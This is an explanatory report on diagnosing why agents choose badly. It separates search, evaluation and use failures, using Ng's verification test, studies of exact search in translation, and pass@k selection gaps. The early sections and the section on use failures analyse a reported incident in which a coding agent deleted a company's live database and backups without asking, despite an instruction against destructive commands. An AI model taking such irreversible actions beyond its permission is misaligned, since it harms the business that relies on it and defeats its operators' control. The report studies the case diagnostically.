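# Evaluation failures and search failures: how to tell why an agent chose badly

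## Two ways to choose badly

An agent, in the broad sense used in economics and computer science, is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or a language model that runs commands on a server. It can choose badly in two ways. In an evaluation failure, the agent misjudges its options and ranks a worse one above a better one. In a search failure, a better option exists but the agent never considers it. These failures need different repairs, since better judgement won't help an agent that never thinks of the right move, and a longer list of moves may not help one that can't recognise the right move on it.

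Real cases rarely come labelled as evaluation or search failures. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call that took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, but that volume also held the live data.

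The agent's written account afterwards supports either explanation of why it chose deletion. In the passage Chandler quotes, the agent said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect staging only, which points to an evaluation failure because it misjudged what the action would do. But in the longer passage that Gizmodo printed, the agent also wrote that it should have asked first "or found a non-destructive solution". Perhaps asking never came up, which would be a search failure. An engineer who believes the first explanation would give the agent Railway's documentation on volumes, while one who believes the second would make it list alternatives before any irreversible step. We can't tell from the account which explanation is right, because a language model composes such a text after the event and doesn't work from a log of the options the agent weighed.

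### Splitting the loss

An agent has a set of options, A, and each option has a true value, V. The agent doesn't know V, so it estimates the value of each option in a considered set S, which is some part of A. It then chooses the option in S with the highest estimate, V̂.

Now let a be the best option in A, b the best option in S, and c the option chosen, with "best" always measured in V. The agent loses V(a) − V(c) compared with the ideal choice. Subtract V(b) and add it back:

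V(a) − V(c) = [V(a) − V(b)] + [V(b) − V(c)]

The search loss is V(a) − V(b), the value the agent lost because the best option was not in S. The evaluation loss is V(b) − V(c), the value it lost by choosing c when b was in S. The two losses add up to exactly V(a) − V(c), the total loss. Neither can be negative, because a is the best option in A, which contains b, and b is the best option in S, which contains c.

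Suppose the three options are worth 100, 80 and 50. The agent considers only the options worth 80 and 50, estimates them at 60 and 70, and takes the one worth 50. Of the 50 points it loses, 20 are search loss and 30 are evaluation loss. The table below starts from this case and changes one thing at a time. It labels each option by its true value, with the agent's estimate after the arrow.

| Case | Considered set, with estimates | Chosen | Search loss | Evaluation loss |
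|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 → 60, 50 → 70 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Perfect evaluator, same set | 80 → 80, 50 → 50 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Wider set, best option rated high | 100 → 90, 80 → 60, 50 → 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider set, best option rated low | 100 → 65, 80 → 60, 50 → 70 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Wider set with an overrated bad option | 100 → 65, 80 → 60, 50 → 70, 10 → 95 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

A perfect evaluator choosing from the same set always gets 80. Widening the set while keeping the same evaluator doesn't guarantee an improvement. The agent may recover all 50 points, make a worse choice, or make the same choice, in which case loss that counted as a search failure now counts as an evaluation failure.

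The evaluation loss is what a perfect evaluator would gain right away, while the search loss is what a perfect search would gain *if the evaluator were already perfect*. With the current evaluator, the gain from searching can be more than 20 points (it is 50 in the third row) or far below zero. A result of "20 search, 30 evaluation" therefore doesn't mean that a team working on search can expect to gain 20 points.

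If deletion was the only option the agent considered in the PocketOS case, a perfect evaluator choosing from that set would also have deleted the volume. The evaluation loss is then zero, however bad the agent's guess about staging was.

A wrong estimate doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If V̂ is 40 points too low for every option, or swaps two options near the bottom, the choice stays the same. Errors do harm when they change which option ranks first, and unfortunately they tend to collect at the top of the ranking. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL? (2020)* works through the simplest case, in which an agent chooses among several actions whose average rewards it must estimate from data. Because the agent uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose, it is more likely to choose an action whose reward the data happen to overstate. The chosen action's estimate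 can therefore be too high even if the estimates are correct on average.

### Predicting an outcome and valuing it

Evaluation has two parts. The agent predicts what state an action leads to, and then puts a value on that state. The part that predicts is the world model. (Looking several moves ahead before scoring a move belongs to evaluation too.) If s is the state that really follows and ŝ the predicted one, U the true worth of a state and Û the agent's valuation of it, the error in the estimate comes apart in the same way as the loss did:

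Û(ŝ) − U(s) = [Û(ŝ) − Û(s)] + [Û(s) − U(s)]

Here Û(ŝ) − Û(s) is the prediction error and Û(s) − U(s) is the valuing error. Unlike the two losses, these errors can have opposite signs and cancel, so an agent can be right by luck. If the PocketOS agent's account is accurate, its error was in prediction. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent considered an erased customer database acceptable.

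In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well planners for simulated robots predict outcomes and, separately, how well they value them. The planners try out sequences of actions in a world model, which predicts what the scene will look like afterwards, and score each sequence by the distance between the predicted scene and an image of the goal. In one door-opening task, the model predicted that the chosen actions would open the door, but the door stayed half open. To find out whether this was typical, the researchers computed the distance twice across tasks from Metaworld, a suite of robot-arm problems, once using the predicted scene and once using the scene the simulator reached. For each version they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked success has a smaller distance than a randomly picked failure (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). It was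 0.94 for real outcomes but only 0.54 for predicted ones. The planners valued outcomes well, but their predictions were close to useless, so developing a better way to compare scenes with goals would have been wasted work on these tasks.

The political scientist Herbert Simon described all of these weak points in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), a study of how organisations make decisions. On prediction, he wrote that knowledge of consequences "is always fragmentary". On valuing, he wrote that values "can be only imperfectly anticipated", and on search, that of the behaviours open to a person "only a very few of all these possible alternatives ever come to mind". By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the economists' ideal chooser as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work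 out which is best.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) concluded that if decision-makers aren't given the alternatives, they have to search for them, so an account of choice needs an account of search. He mentions the economist George Stigler's example of a person shopping for a second-hand car, who weighs the cost of searching further against the expected benefit. Such a buyer may well buy the second-best car in town. The definition used here counts that as a search failure, even though stopping there may have been sensible, because the loss formula leaves out the cost of searching.

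Psychologists study the human version under the name option generation. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* defines it as "the formation of mental representations of candidates for goal-directed action". An option that the surroundings allow but nobody has thought of is therefore in A but not in S. In *Option generation in decision making*, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) suggest that people miss options because they picture the problem too narrowly, though they call the evidence on the mental processes involved scattered and inconclusive. Simon's lecture includes an example of such narrowness. He and DeWitt Dearborn used data on how executives read a written business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly found a sales problem, while manufacturing executives found a problem of internal organisation. The study measured diagnoses, not remedies,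 but people who saw only a sales problem would probably not have listed many reforms of the factory.

### Proposers and evaluators in machine learning

Many AI systems have a proposer that generates options and a separate evaluator that scores them. Coverage is how likely the proposer is to generate good options.

The usual proposer is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Evaluators are more varied. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. A reward model is a network trained to score any output. Its training data is usually people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. A test suite or a person reading the answers can also be the evaluator.

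Best-of-N is about the simplest system one can build from these parts. The policy draws a set S of N candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest evaluator score V̂. Pass@k, a common measure that involves no evaluator, is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct.

Comparing pass@k with best-of-k accuracy makes it possible to measure the search and evaluation losses. Suppose a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and every problem has a correct answer. In an invented example where each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If best-of-10 returns a correct answer on only 40% of problems, the average search loss is about 0.35, because that is the share of problems where none of the ten attempts is correct. The average evaluation loss is about 0.25, the share where at least one attempt was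 correct but the evaluator chose a wrong one.

Many systems aren't built this way. A policy that outputs one action directly produces no list of candidates or scores. If S and V̂ exist in such a system, they are somewhere inside the network. This is roughly true of the PocketOS agent, which is part of why the case is so hard to settle.

### Use failures

So far the agent has always acted on its own ranking. In a use failure, the agent ranks its options correctly but doesn't act on that ranking. If it correctly estimates the options worth 80 and 50 but takes the 50 anyway, it loses the same 50 points as in the first row of the table. The search loss is still 20, but the other 30 are now a use loss. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell this case from the earlier one.

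An agent can fail to carry out the plan it ranked best without anything like weakness of will. The standard planner that Jia and colleagues studied scores thousands of candidate plans, then executes the average plan of its final round, which may not be the plan with the lowest cost. If the average does worse than the plan the cost correctly ranked first, the averaging caused the bad choice, not the search or the cost.

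I think it is too quick to conclude that PocketOS was also a use failure. In its account, the agent quoted the instruction it was under, "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", but that doesn't seem enough to show that it knew better.

The instruction was part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent could quote it afterwards no matter how it had ranked its options when it deleted the storage volume. The quoted rule is also about git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, not storage volumes. The agent may have connected the rule to the deletion only when someone asked.

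### When the estimate steers the search

The loss formula treats the considered set S as fixed. In practice, many searches are guided by V̂, so a bad estimate also affects which options are in S.

Best-first search, a classic method for puzzles and route-finding, keeps a list of the states it has reached and always continues from the one with the highest V̂. If V̂ is too low at the first step of the only good route, the program uses up its budget on other routes and the good route never enters S. Under the formula this is a search loss, even though an error in V̂ caused it. Simon's model of choice has the same weakness. His decision-maker "satisfices", meaning that he stops at the first option that meets his level of aspiration, so one overrated option early on can end the search.

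Errors in V̂ do more damage the more the search relies on it. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks (2021)* describes two ways this happens. Values that are wrongly high can lead the search off course, and noise can make the estimates dip along the correct path, where they should keep rising. The proposed method moves in jumps of several steps. Two states four steps apart differ more in true value than two neighbours do, so noise of a given size is less likely to reverse their order. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems? (2024)* found that classical search algorithms were highly sensitive to the quality of the value function, while one jumping method, AdaSubS, kept nearly the same success rate despite large value errors. AdaSubS uses a separate generator to propose jumps, and it uses the value function at only a fraction of the points in the search.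 An engineer whose search keeps missing good options may therefore be able to fix it either by improving the estimate or by making the search rely on it less.

The robot planners have this problem too. They use the cross-entropy method. In the version Jia and colleagues tested, the planner draws 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, keeps the ten with the lowest cost, and shifts its sampling towards those ten. If the cost function scores a group of bad plans too favourably in an early round, later rounds will mostly explore around that group.

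Researchers don't agree on what to call such cases. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) count a failure as search error whenever another planner with the same world model, cost function and computing budget would have avoided it. This includes cases where the planner missed a good plan, but also cases where it returned a bad plan because the model overrated it, which are evaluation failures under the definitions above. When they changed only how the planner samples actions, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, and they attribute at least 55% of the original failures to search. That figure is useful for deciding whether to replace the planner or the model, but it doesn't mean that in 55% of the failures the planner never considered a good plan.

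## The first test: score a better option the agent did not choose

When an engineer knows of a better option than the one the agent chose, such as the correct transcript of a recording or a human pilot's landing, they can have the agent's own evaluator score it. If the better option scores higher than the agent's choice, the search failed. If it scores the same or lower, the evaluator is at fault, and finding the option wouldn't have helped. Andrew Ng calls this the optimization verification test in his handbook for engineers, *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018).

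In Ng's first example, someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recogniser writes "I love robots". The recogniser can score any sentence, for instance by estimating the probability that it is the right transcript. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000ᴺ sentences of N words, which is too many to score, so the recogniser uses beam search. This builds sentences from left to right and keeps only the K highest-scoring partial sentences at each step. K is called the beam size, and beam search with a beam size of one is called greedy search. If "I love machine learning" scores higher than "I love robots", the engineer should improve the search, perhaps with a wider beam. Otherwise, the engineer should improve the model that computes the scores.

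The agent returns the option in S with the highest V̂, so if the better option has a higher V̂ than the one returned, it wasn't in S, and the search failed. If the better option has a lower V̂, the evaluation failed. Ng also counts a tie as an evaluation failure, because the evaluator should have scored the better option strictly higher. A use failure can produce the same scores as a search failure if the system had the better option in S, ranked it first and still returned something else. The two can be distinguished with a log of the options the system considered.

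### A tally over ten errors

Engineers can learn little from a single error about where to put their effort, so Ng runs the test on each error in a development set, a batch of examples set aside for tuning. The table shows ten invented errors from a speech recogniser. The scores are log-probabilities, so they are all negative, and a score closer to zero is higher.

| Error | Score of correct transcript | Score of output | Fault |
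|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.2 | −11.8 | Evaluator |
| 2 | −9.6 | −9.1 | Evaluator |
| 3 | −17.0 | −19.5 | Search |
| 4 | −22.3 | −15.4 | Evaluator |
| 5 | −12.7 | −12.7 | Evaluator (tie) |
| 6 | −8.8 | −7.9 | Evaluator |
| 7 | −25.1 | −26.0 | Search |
| 8 | −13.5 | −10.2 | Evaluator |
| 9 | −18.4 | −16.6 | Evaluator |
| 10 | −11.9 | −8.3 | Evaluator |

Eight of the ten errors come from the evaluator, so the team should work on the scoring model. Each recording has only one correct transcript, so a perfect search could correct only errors 3 and 7, and error 5 if it broke the tie the right way. In Ng's own example, 95% of the errors come from the evaluator and 5% from the search, and he concludes that improving the search would realistically remove no more than about 5% of the errors.

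Ten errors are too few to choose between the projects when the split is close. If the errors are a random sample, finding eight evaluation failures among the ten is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 44% and 97%, so a six-to-four split would be little reason to prefer one project over the other.

Even a perfect search might not correct the two search errors. In error 3, the correct transcript scores 2.5 points higher than the output, but a third transcript, also wrong, might score higher still, at −16, and a perfect search would return that one. The test compares only two options, so it doesn't show which option the evaluator scores highest.

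### Comparing a human's flight with the agent's

The better option doesn't have to be the best one possible. Ng shows this with a helicopter that has to learn to land with its engine off. The engineer writes a reward function R, which scores a whole flight path, or trajectory. A crash might score −1,000, and a safe landing might score a positive number that depends on how smooth it was. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries to find the trajectory with the highest reward. Suppose its landings are bumpier than a human pilot's.

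The engineer computes R for the pilot's trajectory and for the algorithm's. If the pilot's trajectory gets the higher reward, the reward function ranks the two correctly, and the learning algorithm failed to find a trajectory as good as the pilot's. If not, the reward function needs to be improved. Suppose the pilot lands gently a metre from the target and gets 60, while the algorithm lands hard on the exact spot and gets 75. The reward function gives too much weight to accuracy, and improving the learning algorithm would only make it better at hard, accurate landings.

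In this version of the test, "search" includes everything the learning algorithm tried and everything it did or didn't learn from those attempts, so a verdict of search failure narrows down the fault much less than it does for a beam search.

### Exact search and the empty translation

In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) estimated how often beam search misses the translation that a neural machine translation model scores highest. They gave the model extra candidates from a stronger system that combined several versions of the same model. On a set of telephone conversations, the model's top-scoring candidate from the stronger system's list outscored the one from its own list in only 2.5% of cases. They concluded that the search algorithms were good enough.

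Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, got a very different answer by finding the top-scored output itself. Their program can do this without scoring every possible translation, which would be infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows more translations of up to 20 pieces than there are atoms in the observable universe. A translation's score is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each piece, and all of them are negative, so adding a piece can only lower the score. Once the program has a complete translation that scores −12, it can drop every partial translation that has fallen below −12, along with all of its continuations.

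Stahlberg and Byrne used the score of the beam-search output as the first limit. Their program followed each remaining partial translation to its end before trying the next, and raised the limit whenever it found a complete one with a higher score. This method is too slow for everyday translation, but it always finds the highest-scoring output. They ran it with an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences. The last column gives BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

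| Search | Missed the top-scored output | Empty outputs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. Beam search with a beam size of 100 took ten times as long as with a beam size of 10 and still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

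An empty translation can score higher than a good one because the model multiplies the probabilities of each word. If a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. If the model gives a one in 100,000 chance to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores about ten times higher. Beam search rarely returns the empty translation because it only compares partial translations of the same length. At the first step, stopping is much less probable than the likely first words, so it drops out of the beam.

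Translation researchers count a "search error" whenever the search misses the top-scored output, whether or not that output is good. A search failure, as defined earlier, means missing an option that is truly better. If the top-scored output is an empty translation, missing it is a search error but not a search failure, because the search has luckily avoided a bad output.

The evaluator was bad, but the weak search made this hard to see. A team that responded to the 57.7% figure by perfecting the search would have lowered BLEU from 30.3 to 2.1. Ng's test would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Suppose the human translation scores −15, the beam-search output −17 and the empty translation −12. The test correctly identifies a search failure, but a perfect search would return the empty translation. It therefore makes sense to try a much stronger search on a sample and read the outputs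 before working to improve the search.

Correcting for length didn't fix the evaluator. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. Dividing each score by the translation's length, a common correction, brought lengths back to normal. On the part of the test set where they tried this, exact search reached a BLEU of 36.4, still no better than the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached with a beam of 10 and no correction.

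Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, changed how the model learns to score translations. A standard model has to split a total probability of 1 among all possible translations, so two equally good ones can get at most one half each. Their model makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each possible next word, so several good translations can all score close to 1. On German to English, the standard model's BLEU score fell from 39.6 with a beam of 4 to 23.7 with exact search, while their model's fell only from 39.3 to 39.1. So with the better evaluator, exact search did almost no harm, though it didn't improve the translations either.

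A model that rarely puts the empty translation first can still be a poor evaluator. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Yan, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extended exact search to the ten top-scored translations and compared the model's ranking of them with a ranking by COMET, an automatic quality measure that agrees well with human judgement. The model ranked its own top ten about as well as a random shuffle would, though it did clearly better than chance on translations drawn at random from its whole output. A model that can generally tell good translations from bad may therefore be useless for choosing among the ones it scores highest, which are the ones a strong search finds. One change to the training data cut the share of empty top outputs from 64.7% to 0.93%, but that model still had plenty of room for improvement by the paper's ranking measures.

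### Does this happen outside translation?

This doesn't always happen. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on models that inflect words, for example turning the German *Bruder* into the plural *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, a Transformer (the standard network for language) never gave its top score to the empty string. Greedy search missed the top-scored output in only 0.68% of cases, and beam search with a beam of 10 never missed it. Accuracy was 90.34% with greedy search and 90.37% with exact search.

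They offer two explanations for the contrast with translation. The first is that a word usually has one correct inflection while a sentence has many correct translations, so a translation model has to divide probability among them. The second is that translation may need far more training data than anyone has. They found some support for the second explanation in an older type of model. With only 56 training examples for the language Zarma, its top output was empty 81.25% of the time. They say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

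Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) give evidence for the first explanation in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They used the same type of network for translation and for grammar correction, where there are fewer good answers. In grammar correction, beams larger than 10 always found the top-scored output, and quality levelled off as the beam grew. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed it for more than 20% of sentences. Within each task, greedy search also missed it more often on sentences whose human-written answers varied more, but these correlations were weak (around 0.2).

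General language models have the same problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran exact search on three models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. LLaMA, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, scored an empty reply highest for 70.7% of prompts. Two versions that were trained to follow instructions did so for 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's top reply wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

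Yoshida and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't solve this. Suppose a paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is junk, always one of the same ten texts. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give each junk text a far higher probability than any single good abstract, although it would almost never produce junk when sampling at random. The model's probabilities would be correct, and the mistake would be using them to measure quality.

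### Why a count of search errors can be too low

By Ng's test, more recent speech recognisers seem to make almost no search errors. In *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one model writes a draft transcript and a second model corrects it. They counted a search error when the true transcript scored higher than the output. This happened for 0.00% to 0.92% of sentences, depending on the search method and the data. Evaluator errors, where the true transcript did not score highest, affected 19% to 40% of sentences.

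On the harder of the two test sets, going from greedy search to a beam of 64 cut counted search errors from 0.88% to 0.07% of sentences, but evaluator errors rose from 39.61% to 40.12%. The total fell by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the sentences that stopped being search errors seem to have become evaluator errors. The share of wrong words fell slightly, from 4.70% to 4.46%.

Koch and colleagues point out that their count misses some search errors, because they never know the highest possible score. Suppose the true transcript scores −15, the output −12, and a third transcript that the search never found −9. The search missed the top-scored transcript, but this case is counted only as an evaluator error. So the true number of search errors can be higher than the count, but not lower. Niehues and colleagues' 2.5% could be too low for the same reason, since a list of sensible translations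 from another system is unlikely to include an empty one.

Finding the third transcript wouldn't help if the goal is a perfect transcript, because it is wrong too. It might help if the goal is fewer wrong words, since it could contain one mistake where the output has three. The count is good evidence that a stronger search would make few additional sentences fully correct. Koch and colleagues also suggest that their search is quite effective at finding the most probable output, but the count alone can't support that, because only an exact search could show how often a higher-scoring transcript exists.

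### What the test requires

The test needs an option that is better than the one the agent chose. If a reference transcript contains a typing mistake, an evaluator may rightly score the transcript below the system's output, but the test will still count this as an evaluator error. The option must also be one the agent could have chosen. A helicopter's controller may not be able to copy everything a human pilot does. If it can't, a higher reward for the pilot's landing doesn't show that the learning algorithm missed a better landing the controller could have made.

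Tasks with many good answers need more than one comparison. For example, a human translation may score below the system's output while another good translation scores above it. The evaluator misranked the first pair, but a better search might still have found the second translation. Scoring several good translations of each sentence makes overlooking a search failure less likely.

The engineer must also be able to query the evaluator, and the score must be the one the agent used to choose. For language models, the easiest score to get is the probability of a text. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on a reasoning problem. The test compares the summed log-probabilities of the words in the model's own greedy answer with those of a reference solution written in advance.

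If the prepared solution gets a higher total, greedy search missed a text to which the model assigns a higher probability. A lower total is harder to interpret. Every extra word lowers the total, so a careful solution can score below a short wrong answer because it is longer. It can also score lower because the model would have worded the same reasoning differently. A lower total therefore does not show that the model would classify the solution as wrong. An agent like the one at PocketOS has no separate evaluator to query, so even an engineer who is certain that asking first was the better option cannot find out how the agent would have scored it.

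## The second test: replace one part at a time

The score comparison works only when the engineer can query the evaluator. Component replacement does not need the scores. The engineer replaces one part of the system with a perfect or stronger version, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much the results improve.

A system with a proposer and an evaluator has four versions to compare. The table uses the example from the first section, in which the options are worth 100, 80 and 50 and the agent considers only the last two. Each cell gives the value of the option the agent chooses.

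| | Existing evaluator | Perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Existing proposer | 50 | 80 |
| Perfect proposer | 50 or 100 | 100 |

Here a perfect proposer adds the best option to the candidates the agent already had. As before, the agent gets 100 if the existing evaluator scores the new option at 90, but still gets 50 if the evaluator scores it at 65.

The old candidates have to stay in the set. If the perfect proposer supplied only the best option, the evaluator would have nothing to choose between, and the agent would score 100 however bad the evaluator was.

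Suppose the evaluator gives the best option a score of 65. A team that repairs the evaluator first gains 30 points, then gains 20 more by repairing the proposer. A team that repairs the proposer first gains nothing, then gains 50 points by repairing the evaluator. Both teams finish at 100, but they would disagree about what had been wrong with the system.

### People as perfect parts

Perfect components are rarely available. In a simulated world, researchers can use the simulator as a perfect world model, and elsewhere people can sometimes do a component's job. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues tried using people this way in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), which studies a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns those words into 500 captions, and a reranker picks the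 caption that fits best. In this report's terms, the first two components are the proposer and the reranker is the evaluator.

Crowd workers corrected the output of one component at a time for 1,000 images. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, and workers judged the final captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
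| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker improved the system more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. The workers who replaced the reranker chose from its top ten captions. For about a fifth of the images, they found no good caption among the ten, so better selection can't help with those images.

Some corrections made captions worse. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Workers removed the word, but the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it produced a caption about a person. Correcting the detector's list of activities across all images lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. An engineer who tested only that repair would have dropped it, although it might have helped alongside a better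 language model. Nushi and colleagues recommend improving the detector and the language model together for this reason.

### Pass@k as a perfect selector

The cell with the existing proposer and a perfect evaluator is easy to measure for systems that draw several candidates. A perfect evaluator, which researchers often call an oracle, selects a correct answer whenever at least one of the k candidates is correct, so the system's accuracy is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described pass@k this way in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex.

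To estimate pass@k, they draw n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, are all wrong is the number of ways to pick k from the n − c wrong attempts, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are 56 ways to pick three wrong attempts and 120 ways to pick any three. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 0.49, which is too low on average because the formula allows picking the same attempt twice.

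The selection loss is pass@k minus the accuracy of the answers the system selects. It equals the evaluation loss from the first section, averaged over problems. Codex-S, a version of Codex, solved 37.7% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts and a perfect selector, it solved 77.5%. When Chen and colleagues selected the program with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so the selection loss was 33 percentage points. For the remaining 22.5% of problems, none of the 100 programs was correct.

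The selection loss depends on the selector. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and varied only the method of choosing among them.

| Selector | Accuracy | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 72.3% | 11.7 |
| A different language model | 74.3% | 9.8 |
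| Model-written tests | 75.0% | 9.0 |
| A language model of the same family | 75.8% | 8.2 |
| Tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% | 3.6 |
| Perfect selector | 84.1% | 0 |

The search loss is 15.9 points in every row, because the five programs stay the same.

Hu also splits each selector's gain into repairs and damage. In 339 of 2,888 cases, the first program was wrong but at least one of the other four was correct. The language model of the same family fixed 199 of these, but replaced a correct first program with a wrong one in 98 other cases. The supplied tests fixed 235 and damaged none. A selector with a small net gain may therefore be repairing many cases and damaging nearly as many.

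Selection loss can be small even with a poor evaluator, because the candidate answers may hardly differ. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all five answers were the same in 87.5% of cases, and a perfect selector would gain only 3 points over always taking the first answer. Picking an answer at random would therefore also have had a small selection loss.

An engineer can check such a diagnosis by making the repair. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system for solving visual puzzles whose selector achieved about 95% of what a perfect selector could from five candidates. This suggested that more varied candidates would help and better selection wouldn't. When the researchers switched to a design that generates a broader range of candidates, accuracy with two guesses per puzzle rose from 57.5% to 67.3%.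 The accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate rose by almost the same amount, from 46.4% to 56.2%, which suggests that the gain came from better candidates.

### What the gap can hide

If all k attempts at a problem fail, the proposer may be unable to solve it, or it may have been unlucky. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates blind spots, where the chance of proposing a useful option is zero, from sampling misses. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail 37% of the time. More attempts would help with a sampling miss like this, but not with a blind spot.

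Pass@k also doesn't show what accuracy a team can reach. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that a system can turn coverage into correct answers only if it has a verifier to certify which answers are correct, and most tasks have none. Using more computation to judge answers doesn't always make up for the lack of a verifier. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B judged its own candidate answers. Accuracy levelled off on programming problems as the model used more computation, and it remained far below what perfect selection would achieve on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

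The gap can also widen when the candidates get worse. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) studies robots that choose among several possible actions. Using subsets of more varied actions widened the gap between random and perfect selection, but only because random selection got worse. Perfect selection succeeded no more often than before. An engineer trying to improve a proposer should therefore look at pass@k as well as the gap.

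### Bad tests or bad use of them

A selection loss can come from poor evidence about the candidates or from poor use of that evidence. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) measured both for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model from 2024. The model wrote up to 500 programs for each task and also wrote the tests for choosing among them. The selection rule CodeT then looked for groups of programs that behave alike and pass many of the tests. Separate tests, not available to CodeT, determined whether the chosen program was correct.

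Each program has a pattern of passes and failures on the model's tests. If a correct program and a wrong one have the same pattern, a selector that uses only these results can't tell them apart. Galanti and colleagues therefore calculated how often a selector would succeed if it always chose the best available pattern. If CodeT succeeds less often than this, it is using the test results badly. If the best choice of pattern does worse than pass@500, the tests can't separate right programs from wrong ones. The table gives percentages of tasks, and the last column is what remains after the other three.

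| Benchmark | Solved | Test results used badly | Tests can't separate programs | No correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7 | 7.0 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks had no correct program after 500 attempts, so neither better tests nor a better selection rule could have helped on them. On BigCodeBench, a better selection rule could gain at most 7 points with the existing tests, and better tests could add up to another 18.6.

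One obvious repair is to have a larger model write the tests. When Galanti and colleagues tried this with a 32-billion-parameter model, keeping the programs the same, accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. When a stronger part makes little difference, either the old part was good enough or the new one has the same fault. Here, the larger model's tests seem to have missed many of the same errors, so the small change doesn't show that the original tests were good enough.

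The 57% isn't a fixed limit either. In a separate batch of samples with 50 attempts, 63% of LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct program, so some of those failures were sampling misses.

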